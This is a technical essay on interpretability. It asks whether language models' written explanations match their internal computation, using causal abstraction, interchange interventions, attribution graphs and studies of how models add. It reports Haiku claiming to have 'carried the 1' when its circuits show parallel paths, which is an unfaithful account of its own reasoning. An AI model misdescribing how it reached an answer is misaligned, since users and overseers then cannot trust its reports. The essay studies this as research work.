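Connecting the two models requires an alignment, which *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) defines as follows. The alignment divides the network's variables into non-overlapping groups, one for each variable of the small model and one for leftovers. It gives each group except the leftovers a function that translates its activations into a value of the corresponding variable. The small model is a constructive causal abstraction of the network if changing a group of activations and then translating the result gives the same values as translating first and then making the corresponding change in the small model.

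Probably no set of neurons holds only a + b. Researchers therefore tend to apply an invertible function that re-expresses a layer's activations in new coordinates, and then divide up those coordinates instead of the neurons. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, call this function the alignment map, $\phi$. Suppose $\phi$ splits the activations into a part $z_S$, meant to hold a + b, and a remainder $z_{\text{rest}}$.

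To test the alignment we would like to set $z_S$ to 9, but nobody knows in advance what a 9 looks like in those coordinates. An interchange intervention gets round this by borrowing the value from another run. The researcher runs the network on a base input $x$ and on a source input $x'$ and combines the activations:

$$h' = \phi^{-1}\left(z_S(x'),\; z_{\text{rest}}(x)\right)$$

The network then runs the rest of its computation from $h'$ as usual. The same swap in the small model sets S to its value from the source and leaves c unchanged, which gives a prediction for the network's output.

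If the base is (1, 2, 3) and the source is (4, 5, 6), the first sum of the source is 9, so the rationale predicts an output of 9 + 3 = 12 after the swap. An output of 12 supports the alignment and therefore the step. An output of 15 counts against the alignment, since the swapped part seems to contain the finished total. An output of 6 means the answer does not depend on that part, although a + b could still be elsewhere.

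Unfortunately, 12 is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose the model adds b and c first and then a, and the swapped part holds b + c. The source supplies 5 + 6 = 11, the base supplies its own 1, and the output is again 12. Every number in this source is 3 higher than in the base, so swapping the sum of any two of them raises the answer by 6. A source of (5, 4, 9) gives the same prediction for the rationale but separates it from the alternatives:

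| Content of the swapped part | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (5, 4, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 12 |
| b + c | 12 | 14 |
| a + c | 12 | 16 |
| the finished total | 15 | 18 |
| nothing the answer depends on | 6 | 6 |

If some part of the layer gives 14 with the second source, and no part of the network gives 12, the rationale is wrong about the order of addition. The researcher would also know what the model does instead, so this result refutes the rationale more convincingly than failing to find a + b would.

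With many pairs of base and source, the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(x,\,x') \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[\, N(x, x') = A(x, x') \,\right]$$

Here $D$ is the set of pairs, $N(x, x')$ is the network's output after the swap, $A(x, x')$ is the small model's output after the corresponding swap, and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. Geiger and colleagues use this value to measure approximate abstraction, which fits the view that faithfulness comes in degrees.

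How informative an IIA is depends on the pairs used. If all of them were like (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), a model that adds b and c first could score a perfect 1 for the wrong rationale. Pairs with the same first sum are also uninformative. With a source of (2, 1, 7), the prediction is 6, which is also what the model outputs when the swap does nothing. An average over many sums is evidence about a general method, but the rationale describes one pass. A model that adds small numbers in one way and large ones in another might get a middling score even though its explanation of 1 + 2 + 3 is accurate. To judge that explanation, the researcher should keep (1, 2, 3) as the base and vary the source.

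Interchange interventions test a rationale more specifically than the inhibition experiments on attribution graphs do, because the rationale has to predict the new answer, not just that the old one becomes less likely. If its predictions are correct across many well-chosen sources, a vaguer dependence on the same features can't easily explain the result.

Tan (2023) applied causal abstraction to chains of thought in *Causal Abstraction for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Arithmetic Word Problems*. Tan took the causal model from the written reasoning and used interventions to test whether the intermediate tokens affected the final answer in the way the reasoning described. Correct answers tended to go with correct chains of thought. When the chain was correct, the models behaved to a fairly large extent as its causal model predicted, and the models that matched it more closely also seemed to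 be more accurate overall. Tan concluded that other internal processes may also be involved in some models.

The test is good for the pass that produces the answer but, as with the marbles, it doesn't show how the model got the numbers it had already written.

### What outputs alone can show

Outputs cannot show the order of addition in the example, because (a + b) + c and a + (b + c) are always equal. In the theory, a table of inputs and outputs is a causal model with two nodes, and *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) points out that this model is already a causal abstraction of the network. A rationale can therefore agree with the network at this level just by giving the same answers as the network. Its intermediate steps can be tested only when the small model has variables for them.

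Parcalabescu and Frank apply similar reasoning to the best-known tests of written explanations. One test inserts words into the input and counts the explanation as unfaithful if the answer changes but the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words. Another turns the explanation into a new input and checks whether the model still gives the same answer. Others add a hint, or put a mistake into the chain of thought. Because all of these tests edit and compare text, Parcalabescu and Frank argue that they measure self-consistency, meaning whether the model's outputs agree with one another, rather than whether an explanation corresponds to the process behind the answer.

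They argue that a model could use different internal processes to answer and to explain, and that the two outputs could be fully consistent even if the processes shared no parameters. They therefore consider self-consistency necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. They also compared the tests on 11 open models and five tasks, and found that the results differed between tests for the same models and data. The tests therefore can't all be measuring the same thing, though some may still measure faithfulness.

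I hesitate to say that a faithful explanation must stay consistent with what the model says after a small edit to the question. A model might accurately explain how it reached one answer, then use a different method on the edited question and explain that method badly. The two outputs would look inconsistent even though the first explanation was faithful. Failing such a test is therefore a reason, perhaps a strong one, to suspect the explanation, but it doesn't prove the explanation unfaithful.

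Parcalabescu and Frank's own measure, CC-SHAP, is somewhat closer to the model's workings. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit, to estimate how much each input token contributes to the answer and to the explanation, and compares the two profiles. For 1 + 2 + 3, it might show that the answer and the explanation both depend on all three numbers. They present it as another measure of self-consistency, which is accurate because agreement between the profiles doesn't show which numbers the model added first.

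Foutter and colleagues reach the same conclusion about their driving models. They train a critic to check whether the scene, the justification, the named manoeuvre and the path are consistent. A model that met their strict causal requirement would pass every check, but a model that computes the path separately and writes a consistent justification could pass too. They accept the critic as a substitute because the causal requirement calls for controlled interventions, which they consider generally impractical as a direct training objective. Interventions are practical enough for checking a single explanation of a sum.

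Parcalabescu and Frank doubt that looking inside a model would settle whether its explanation is faithful. Even with access to the parameters, they write, it is unclear how much the parts that produce the answer and the explanation may differ before the explanation stops being faithful. I don't think these parts need to overlap at all for a post-hoc explanation. A person can solve a problem with one set of skills and describe the solution accurately with another. The explanation only needs to be true of the earlier pass that produced the answer, and its causal model can be tested on that pass without examining how the model wrote the explanation.

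### The objection that almost anything fits

The theory of causal abstraction has a serious problem of its own. The objection goes as follows.

1. A rationale has the right structure if there is some alignment under which the network and the rationale's causal model agree about the results of interchange interventions.
2. The theory sets no limit on how complicated the alignment map may be, provided that it is invertible and works layer by layer.
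3. Without such a limit, an alignment exists between any network that solves a task and any algorithm that solves it.
4. Therefore every correct algorithm has the right structure, and finding a match tells us nothing about the network.

The third premise is a theorem that Sutter and colleagues proved under five assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for text. Each layer must have a different activation for every input, so that no information about the input is lost. For each layer and each possible output, some activation of that layer must produce that output. The network must have enough room, in the right order, for the algorithm's variables. The network must also solve the task.

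These conditions suffice because, if every input produces a distinct activation, a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input from its activation and compute whatever the algorithm would have computed. If every output also has an activation that produces it, the map can select one that leads to the answer the algorithm would give after a swap. All the interesting calculation then takes place in the map, and the network is little more than a lookup table.

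I see no easy way to dismiss the theorem's assumptions as unrealistic. Sutter and colleagues show that the assumption about distinct activations almost surely holds for transformers before training, if one ignores rounding. The assumption about outputs can fail in principle, but language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem covers only swaps of values that some input could produce, but those are the swaps researchers use.

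The theorem guarantees that a map exists but not that it can be found, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps using distributed alignment search. This method, from earlier work by Geiger and colleagues, adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after swaps agree with the algorithm's predictions. One task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The algorithm's only intermediate variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA.

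With flexible nonlinear maps, this algorithm fitted Pythia language models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters, including the two smallest, which never learn the task. It also fitted randomly initialised models, with an IIA of 100%. An untrained network cannot track the order of the names in any useful sense, so the fit must come from the map.

In a separate task, which asks whether two pairs of vectors are both equal or both unequal, one proposed algorithm was harder to match. It copies the first vector and works out the rest in a single step. Its IIA stayed around 50% with every type of map, about what guessing would give. Sutter and colleagues suspect that their nonlinear map was too small. That is plausible, but the theorem's claim about "any algorithm" still goes further than the experiments.

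Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, reached a related conclusion without elaborate maps. They trained networks small enough that they could list more or less all the candidate explanations. The first network computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true, and has two hidden layers of three neurons each. They looked for explanations in two ways.

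In one search, they ran each possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 circuits that compute XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read the neurons of each circuit as logic gates, such as AND and OR, so that the gates agree with the activations. They found about 536 consistent readings per circuit, and 45,543 in total. In the other search, they started with two algorithms for XOR and looked for groups of neurons that match the intermediate steps with an IIA of 1. They found 159 such alignments, with at least one for each algorithm.

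Similar results appeared across many small networks. Fewer than 2% had exactly one perfect alignment of this kind, and none had exactly one reading of a circuit. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. The median fell when a network had to learn several logic gates at once, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

For someone judging a rationale, much of this variety is harmless. "Add a and b" makes no claim about which neurons do the adding, so it doesn't matter if a + b can be located in several places. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise treats it as a plain fact that many alignments can connect the same network to the same causal model. The damaging result is that two different algorithms fitted one network perfectly, because a rationale would describe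 one and not the other. (It is also possible that a network really does contain two routes that back each other up, in which case both descriptions are true.)

The toy task probably exaggerates the problem. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so few experiments could tell one explanation from another. Addition has far more possible inputs, and as the table above shows, a well-chosen source can separate explanations that another source cannot. Méloux and colleagues admit that their networks are very different from language models, but reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

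### Replies to the objection

Most replies leave the theorem alone and change the first premise, so that a match requires more than the existence of some alignment.

The usual remedy is to allow only linear maps. In the experiments on names, linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in the fully trained model, and their success roughly followed the model's progress at the task, as it should if they measure the model's computation. But Sutter and colleagues note that the linear maps sometimes had a higher IIA than the model's accuracy, which suggests that they too had partly learned the task, and that there is no proof that models store everything linearly.

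*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) treats the choice of map as part of the broader question of which operations on a system may count as evidence that it implements a computation. Small recurrent networks can learn nonlinear representations, but when the paper appeared, no causal variable in a pretrained large language model was known to have one. Linearity is therefore a sensible working assumption, though a single good counterexample could overturn it.

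Even linear maps can mislead, as *Parasite Features* (2026) demonstrates with a neuron that plays no causal role. Suppose a model stores the grammatical number of a subject along one direction, +1 for singular and −1 for plural, and uses it to choose the verb. An extra neuron records the subject's gender as +2 or −2, and nothing depends on it. Now suppose we take two singular subjects, the first with gender +2 and the second with −2, and replace the first's activation along a direction at 45° to both with the second's. The first subject's gender value falls from +2 to 0, but its number value also falls by 2, from +1 to −1, so the model produces a plural verb. The swap has copied information from a direction the model doesn't use into one it does, which makes gender appear to control the verb.

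Attribution graphs offer some protection against this. Researchers train the transcoder before they see the rationale, so the features can't adapt to it, and a feature for the idle neuron should have negligible outgoing edges, if any. Researchers still choose which features to group and what to call them, which leaves considerable freedom, since 55 nodes have about 36 quadrillion subsets. A researcher who settles the groups before intervening has much better evidence than one who adjusts them until the rationale fits.

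Another check is to test the map on held-out inputs. Sutter and colleagues regard the perfect map in their theorem as an extreme form of overfitting, and they found that maps trained on one set of names failed on sentences with entirely different names. But when the new sentences reused names from training, the maps still worked, even for untrained models. So in the addition example, the test should include numbers the map has never seen, not just new combinations of the same numbers.

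Untrained models are useful as a control. If the same procedure finds "add a and b, then add c" in a network with random weights, its success with the trained network is no evidence for the rationale. When someone learns an alignment from data, I would want to see this control and results for at least one rival algorithm. An IIA of 0.95 for the rationale means little if "add b and c, then add a" also gets 0.95 on pairs that should distinguish the two algorithms.

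Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle such ties. In experiments by Méloux and colleagues, preferring the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation, and they ask why one extra node should disqualify a different account. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to account for every part of the network, including a causal reason for ignoring the parts it leaves out. IIA in its current form does not require this. The requirement would add a standard of completeness to the standard of structure, and it would rule out some of the rival explanations, though nobody knows how many.

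One can also deny that uniqueness matters. Méloux and colleagues discuss, with some sympathy, a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict and control the model. Several explanations can do so at once. Physicists, for example, use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different things but predict the same results.

The pragmatist's approach works well for an engineer who wants to steer a model. It works less well for a rationale, which is supposed to report what happened in a particular pass. If the available evidence supports "add a and b first" and "add b and c first" equally, the pragmatist may use whichever is more convenient, but has no grounds for calling the model's own explanation faithful. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue instead that each model has a single ideal explanation in terms of its learned internal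 structures. Even if they are right, a researcher still has to find an experiment for which the two orders of addition predict different results.

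## Step-by-step text and parallel pathways

When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had added 36+59, it said that it added the ones to get 15, "carried the 1", and then added the tens, 3+5+1, to get 9. Each step in this explanation uses the result of the previous one, but the attribution graph's paths for the last digit and the rough size of the sum meet only near the end.

Text presents steps one at a time, so it can't exactly mirror a parallel computation. That alone is not a fair reason to call a written explanation unfaithful. But Haiku's explanation differs from its computation in more than the order it gives to parallel steps.

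### How Haiku gets 95

Ameisen and colleagues traced the sum with the prompt "calc: 36+59=". To find out what each feature does, they ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted the feature's activity at the equals sign. A feature that responds to sums of a certain size shows up as a diagonal band, and one that responds to last digits shows up as a grid. Three main paths lead from the two numbers to the answer:

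- On the ones-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed a feature for that pair, written _6 + _9. It feeds a feature for sums ending in 5.
- On the low-precision path, features for adding something near 57 feed one for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which feeds a feature for sums near 92.
- A path of moderate precision starts from the numbers themselves and helps to narrow down the size of the sum.

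Ameisen and colleagues call features such as _6 + _9 "lookup-table features" because each stores one entry of an addition table. The paths come together in features for sums ending in 95 and in the output.

If the estimate of 92 is off by less than 5, the only possible sum ending in 5 is 95, because the next closest, 85, is 7 away. Both paths are needed, because the last digit alone would leave 20 possible sums of two whole numbers below 100, and the rough size alone would leave nine.

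This procedure gets the tens digit right without a carry. A person who adds only the tens digits gets 80 and needs the carried 1 to reach 90. The model's estimate starts from values near 36 and near 60, so it already takes the ones digits into account.

There is some real sequence within each path, and Ameisen and colleagues explain why there has to be. A feature's input is a sum of contributions from the two numbers, $f(x, y) = u(x) + v(y) + b$, which means that

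$$f(1,4) + f(2,3) = f(1,3) + f(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" should be active for 1+4 and 2+3, so both terms on the left must be positive. Then at least one term on the right is also positive, so the feature incorrectly responds to 1+3 or 2+4. The model needs an intermediate step between the two numbers and their sum, and the lookup features provide it.

### What the interventions test

Ameisen and colleagues inhibited one supernode at a time and measured the effects on everything downstream. Inhibiting the ones-digit feature of either number suppressed the whole ones-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the features for sums near 92. Inhibiting the low-precision features of either number suppressed the low-precision path but not the ones-digit path.

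Only one of these results is evidence against a carry. Disturbing the ones changed Haiku's estimate of the size only slightly, but in the school method it should have lost or altered the carry, and the estimate with it. The other result, that disturbing the tens left the ones-digit path intact, also fits the school method, because the ones never depend on the tens.

The changed answers are more striking but less informative. Suppressing the feature for the final 6 made Haiku confidently answer 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the ones column. Suppressing the feature for the final 9 made it answer 91, although adding 6 and 6 would have given 92. Ameisen and colleagues advise caution in interpreting such number patterns.

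Even the answer 98 is consistent with both accounts. A child who misread 36 as 39 would also get 98, because 9+9 produces a carry just as 6+9 does. The same is true of a related experiment by Lindsey and colleagues, in which the model has to predict the year in a journal citation. The year is 1995, which is the volume number, 36, added to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. Replacing _6 + _9 with _9 + _9 changed the prediction to 1998.

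A better test would replace _6 + _9 with a pair that produces no carry, such as _1 + _2. If the tens depend on a carry, the answer should be 83, since 3 and 5 make 8 with no carry to add. If the paths are parallel, it should be 93, the number ending in 3 closest to 92. A result of 93 would be much stronger evidence for parallel paths than the 98, because only the parallel account predicts it.

### The explanation, claim by claim

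Lindsey and colleagues also graphed the computation behind the 95 that Haiku gave in the conversation, just before it explained itself, and found the same features as in the short prompt. This graph covers the forward pass that Haiku's explanation is about.

The evidence supports "I added the ones." Haiku does combine the 6 with the 9, and the answer depends on the result. Looking the result up still counts as adding, since most adults do the same with one-digit sums. The "15" goes beyond the evidence, though. The path establishes only that the sum ends in 5, and the next claim needs the leading 1.

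"Carried the 1" implies that the model computed a carried 1 and that the tens digit depended on the ones digits. The researchers report no feature for a carried 1, and the intervention on the ones digits is evidence against that dependence. The intervention is stronger evidence than the missing feature, because the transcoder may not have learned a feature for the carried 1 even if the model computed it.

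"Then added the tens (3+5+1=9)" is partly right at best. The model does work out how large the sum is, and its answer depends on that. But the size path adds approximate values of the full numbers, not the digits 3 and 5, and it receives no 1 from the ones column. The claim therefore fails the standard of structure, though it might pass if a reader asked only whether the model did something about the tens.

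The last words of the explanation, "resulting in 95", are true, and they correctly make the answer depend on both parts of the work.

Haiku could have written, "6 and 9 give a last digit of 5, and the total is a little over 90, so it must be 95." That would fit the graph well, although it too gives the last digit before the approximate total, whereas the model worked on both in parallel.

### When a written order is wrong

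An attribution graph has no cycles, because its edges run only from earlier layers to later ones. The notation $u \prec v$ means that a path leads from node $u$ to node $v$. This relation is a partial order, meaning that it ranks some pairs of nodes but not others. A linear extension is an ordering of all the nodes in which $u$ comes before $v$ whenever $u \prec v$. Most graphs have several linear extensions.

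A rationale is faithful about order if it meets two conditions:

1. Whenever it presents $v$ as depending on $u$, the graph has a path from $u$ to $v$.
2. Whenever it says that $u$ happened before $v$, the graph has no path from $v$ to $u$.

Under the second condition, the text must present the steps it mentions in an order that is a linear extension of their dependencies, meaning that each step comes after any mentioned steps it depends on. Serial text is therefore unfaithful about order only if it describes a dependence that is not in the graph or reverses one that is.

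A simplified version of Haiku's graph has four nodes:

- L, the pair of last digits, 6 and 9
- E, a sum ending in 5
- R, a rough sum near 92
- A, the answer 95

The edges are L → E, E → A and R → A. Of the 24 ways to arrange four nodes in a line, three are consistent with these edges: L, E, R, A; L, R, E, A; and R, L, E, A. The school method is a chain from the ones to the carry to the tens to the answer, so it allows only one order.

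Haiku's explanation deals with the ones, then the tens, then the answer, which roughly matches the admissible order L, E, R, A. The word "then" is harmless if it means only that one step comes after another. The problem is the "+1" in "3+5+1", which makes the size of the sum depend on the ones digits' result, even though the graph has no path from E to R.

Words such as "so" and "because" matter more than the order of the steps, since they show which results depend on which. "The answer is 95, because the last digit is 5 and the total is near 92" gets every dependence right, even though the answer comes first. "The total is near 92, so the last digit is 5" is wrong because the last digit doesn't depend on the estimate. It would also be wrong to write that the model worked out 95 first and got the last digit from it, because the answer depends on the last digit.

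Sometimes the graph supports only one order of steps. When Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the expression (4 + 5) * 3, features for 4 + 5 fed into later steps that led to 27. A rationale that says the model added first and then multiplied therefore has the order right.

Applying the criterion requires deciding what counts as a path. Features share the residual stream, so almost any two have at least a small weight between them. A useful rule is to count only paths that survive pruning, and to check the important ones by intervention. Because attention is frozen, the graph may lack a dependence that the original model has.

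Layers in a forward pass run one after another, so if the ones lookup happens in layer 10 and the estimate in layer 14, "first the last digit, then the size" is literally true and the reverse is false. Judging an explanation by layer order is fair if it mentions layers, but seems too strict for ordinary explanations, because people who ask how a model got an answer want to know what led to what. The timing is also hard to establish. Each path extends over several layers, so the two usually overlap, and a cross-layer transcoder can collapse a chain of steps into a few early features, as it did with Copenhagen and Denmark.

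### Does the carry describe the function or the mechanism?

A defender of Haiku could say that the carry is a fact about the sum, whatever method is used to compute it. The tens digit of 36+59 is one more than 3+5 because 6+9 is at least 10. Any method that gets the tens digit right must somehow account for this.

Quirke and Barez (2023) provide some support for this view in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, which lists the tasks that any correct addition algorithm has to perform. For each column, the algorithm has to add the two digits, ignoring any carry, and determine whether they produce a carry and whether they sum to exactly 9, since a column that sums to 9 passes on a carry from its right. On this view, Haiku did carry the 1, at least in the sense that it computed a function in which a 1 is carried.

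But in that sense, so does a printed table of all 10,000 sums, and so does a person who starts at 59 and counts up 36. "I carried the 1" would then be true of anything that answers 95, and the user would learn nothing about Haiku from it. The user asked how the model got the answer, and Haiku replied in the past tense with a series of intermediate results, which make sense only as a claim about the mechanism.

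The requirements that Quirke and Barez list are better understood as information that a correct answer must reflect, and they don't have to correspond to separate components. A probe might well recover "there is a carry" from Haiku's activations, because when the numbers are 36 and 59, a sum near 92 implies a carry. The model would then represent the carry, but the tens digit might not depend on that representation.

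The defence is partly right, because people who ask "How did you get that?" sometimes want a reason to believe the answer, and the school method proves that 36+59 is 95. It is probably also what a pupil needs to hear. A model could write, "You can check this by adding the ones and carrying the 1," which offers the proof without misdescribing how the model got the answer.

### How other models add

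Whether a model carries digits when it adds depends on how it was trained and how it splits numbers into tokens. Most of the relevant studies use models from 2024 or earlier, including Haiku 3.5 (2024), and none shows how the newest models add.

#### Models that read a number as one token

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama 3 models, all of which read small numbers as single tokens. They concluded that these models do arithmetic with an unordered "bag of heuristics". For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron activates because the result lies between 150 and 180, and raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Many such neurons each slightly raise the logit of the correct answer, 158. Of the 3,200 most important neurons for each arithmetic operation in Llama 3 8B, 91% fitted a type of heuristic that the researchers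 had defined.

To test this, they removed all the neurons of one type and measured accuracy on the problems that type should help with. Accuracy fell by 29 percentage points on average, from about 95%. They attribute the remaining accuracy partly to the other heuristics, which still support the right answer.

If a model does arithmetic with a bag of heuristics, a written step about carrying doesn't match anything the model computes. A rationale can list the heuristics in any order, as long as it doesn't present one as depending on another. Nikankin and colleagues caution that models which read numbers digit by digit might work differently.

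*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) shows that the findings from Haiku do not depend on transcoders. It traced circuits through the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found some neurons for the ones digit of a sum and others for the tens digit of the finished sum, with any carry already included. The written step "The tens digit is 9" could therefore match a neuron in this model even if "I carried the 1" matched nothing.

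Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, started from the way models represent numbers. In GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, they found that the activations for a number $a$ are close to a linear function of

$$\left[\,a,\ \cos\tfrac{2\pi a}{T},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi a}{T}\,\right] \quad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

Each period $T$ gives the number a position on a circle, and the circles combine with the linear term $a$ to form a generalised helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by rotation, as on a clock. Take 36 + 59. On the circle with period 10, each unit is a turn of 36°, so 36 sits at 216° and 59 at 324°. These angles add up to 540°, a full turn plus 180°, which is the position of 5, the last digit of the sum. On the circle with period 100, each unit is 3.6°, and the two angles add up to 342°, the position of 95.

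The full turn on the smaller circle corresponds to the 1 that a person would carry. A position on that circle doesn't record the turn, and the result on the larger circle doesn't depend on it.

In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token, the MLPs of layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits. The explanation "I took both numbers, combined them and read off the result" would describe these steps accurately and in the right order. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate how the MLPs combine the helices, and they suspect that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use, especially in Llama. Their results therefore don't support a written step about carrying a digit, but they also don't explain the step where a carry would have to occur.

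A model may use the same mechanism for many tasks. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B reuses a single base-10 mechanism for months, weekdays and times of day. If so, a written rationale that counts forward from October month by month would deserve as much suspicion as Haiku's description of carrying digits.

#### Small networks that do carry

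Some networks do carry digits when they add. In *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, Kruthoff (2024) trained small transformers to add three-digit numbers, with one token per digit. In the two-layer version, the first layer adds the digits in each column and computes whether the sum is at least 10. Attention in the second layer determines which columns receive a carried 1, and the final MLP adds it.

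Removing that MLP shows how specialised it is. In sums where both the ones and the tens produce a carry, the network without it still got the ones digit right 99% of the time, but its tens digit was exactly one too low in 99% of cases and its hundreds digit in 86%. "Carried the 1" would be true of this network by the standard of structure, because the tens digit depends on a carry from the ones.

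The network performs each step on all columns at once. For 036+059, it would add 3 and 5 while it adds 6 and 9, and then use the carry to raise the 8 to 9. A rationale could describe the two columns in either order, as long as the carry comes after the sum of the ones and the final 9 comes after the carry. Kruthoff found the same scheme in other small models, but only suggestive evidence for it in three language models with 7 billion parameters.

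The one-layer network that Quirke and Barez trained to add five-digit numbers computes each digit of the answer in a separate stream, from the highest digit to the lowest. For a middle digit, one attention head adds the digits in that column, and two others check the next two columns to the right for carries. A written step that describes carrying would match the network's computation on an ordinary sum, but not on 445+555, where the carry has to pass through several columns. The network doesn't track carries that far and often gets such sums wrong.

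*Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (2026) suggests that training explains why small networks learn to carry when large ones don't. Its small multiplication network uses a space before each digit of the answer and encodes the incoming carry there. The paper argues that large models' pretraining data never required them to carry systematically.

#### Models that write one digit at a time

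A language model that writes numbers digit by digit must anticipate any carry, because it writes the tens before the ones. Haiku avoids this problem when it writes 95 in one step.

Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025), in *The Lookahead Limitation*, found that Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B look only one column ahead when adding. For 147+255, the first digit of the answer depends on whether the tens column produces a carry. The tens digits add up to 9, so they produce a carry only if the ones column does. A model that looks only at the tens column therefore can't determine whether the first digit is 3 or 4.

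Baeumel and colleagues calculate that this strategy should get the first digit right 97.4% of the time, close to the 97.1% they measured for Gemma and the 94.6% for Mistral without examples in the prompt. The calculation treats all 19 possible column sums as equally likely, but with random digits a sum of 9 occurs one time in ten. That lowers the expected accuracy to about 95%, so the close match with Gemma is partly luck. Their other evidence is more convincing: on problems designed to separate the cases, both models had trouble with the first digit mainly when the tens added up to 9. As the models produced that digit, probes could read the last digit of the answer less than 24% of the time.

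Suppose Gemma answers 402 and explains that 7+5 makes 12, so it carried a 1 to the tens, which made 10, and then carried another 1 to the hundreds. The answer and the arithmetic are correct, but the explanation is probably a false account of how Gemma chose the 4, because the model seems to have had little information about the ones column at that point.

The best evidence for a carry in a pretrained model comes from Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Addition*. They had Qwen3-4B add three ten-digit numbers and examined its final-layer activations as it wrote each digit. The activations form ten clusters, one per digit, and each cluster divides further according to the carry that the column should receive. The carry also seems to be a matter of degree. If $r_j$ is the sum of the digits $j$ columns to the right, Wen and colleagues define the carry potential as

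$$\Phi = \sum_{j \ge 1} \frac{r_j}{10^j}$$

and the correct carry is $\Phi$ rounded down. For the hundreds digit of 123+392+136, the tens add up to 14 and the ones to 11, so $\Phi$ is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51 and the carry is 1. The activations vary smoothly with $\Phi$, and wrong digits tend to occur in the gaps between clusters. Wen and colleagues explain the errors as noise that pushes the model's estimate of $\Phi$ past a whole number.

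If they are right, "I carried the 1" is approximately true of Qwen3-4B, though "I estimated a carry of about 1.5 and rounded it down" would be more accurate. Their evidence comes mostly from probes and maps of the activations, so it is stronger evidence that the model represents a carry than that the model uses it. For 36 + 59 = 95, Qwen would write the 9 before the 5, but a rationale that mentions the ones digits first would still follow the order of the computation, because the carry estimate depends on the ones digits and the 9 depends on that estimate.

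## Redundant routes to the same answer

Haiku needs both of its main routes to add 36 and 59, but on other prompts a model may have two routes that could each produce the answer alone. A rationale that names one of them can describe a real part of the computation even if the model would have given the same answer without that route.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses logic gates to describe the difference. Inputs form an AND gate when a component responds only if all of them are present, and an OR gate when any one of them is enough. In an ADDER gate, each input contributes its own amount, so losing one weakens the effect without ending it. Chen and colleagues found that AND gates often connect paths with different functions, much like the two paths in Haiku's sum, while OR gates typically connect several backup paths for the same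 function. An answer is overdetermined when each of two or more routes would be enough to produce it.

### Why removal can miss a cause

One way to test a written step is to disable the matching part of the graph and see whether the answer changes. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains why this test fails when the answer is overdetermined, using an example from the philosophy of causation. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have broken it, so by this test, neither rock did.

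Suppose two neurons in a network each push a third one close to its maximum. When both are active, the second push adds almost nothing, so removing either neuron has little effect. A search that tests each component by removing it alone would discard both.

Mueller separates this from preemption, in which Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's arrives. The bottle would still have broken without Suzy's rock, but only her rock broke it. For someone judging a rationale, "Billy's rock broke the bottle" is at least partly true if the rocks landed together and false if his came second, but removing one rock at a time gives the same result in both cases.

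Mueller recommends adding the opposite experiment: activating a component where it is normally inactive to see whether the behaviour appears. Chen and colleagues argue formally that the two experiments complement each other. Removing parts from a normal run recovers complete AND gates but not complete OR gates, while restoring parts to a corrupted run does the reverse. They also show that the smallest circuit that reproduces a model's output needs only one input from each OR gate. Such a circuit can therefore pass the usual faithfulness test with a whole route missing, so a written step's absence from it is weak evidence that the model did not compute that step.

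Attribution graphs can show both of two redundant routes because they rank edges by their strength in the original run, rather than by the effect of a removal.

It is uncertain how common strict overdetermination is. In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He noted that causes in networks usually add up, so each has a measurable effect.

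### Two routes from Dallas to Austin

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for hidden two-step reasoning with prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is". They call the unstated link, here Stevie Wonder, the bridge entity. Texas is the bridge entity in the prompt Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku, "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is".

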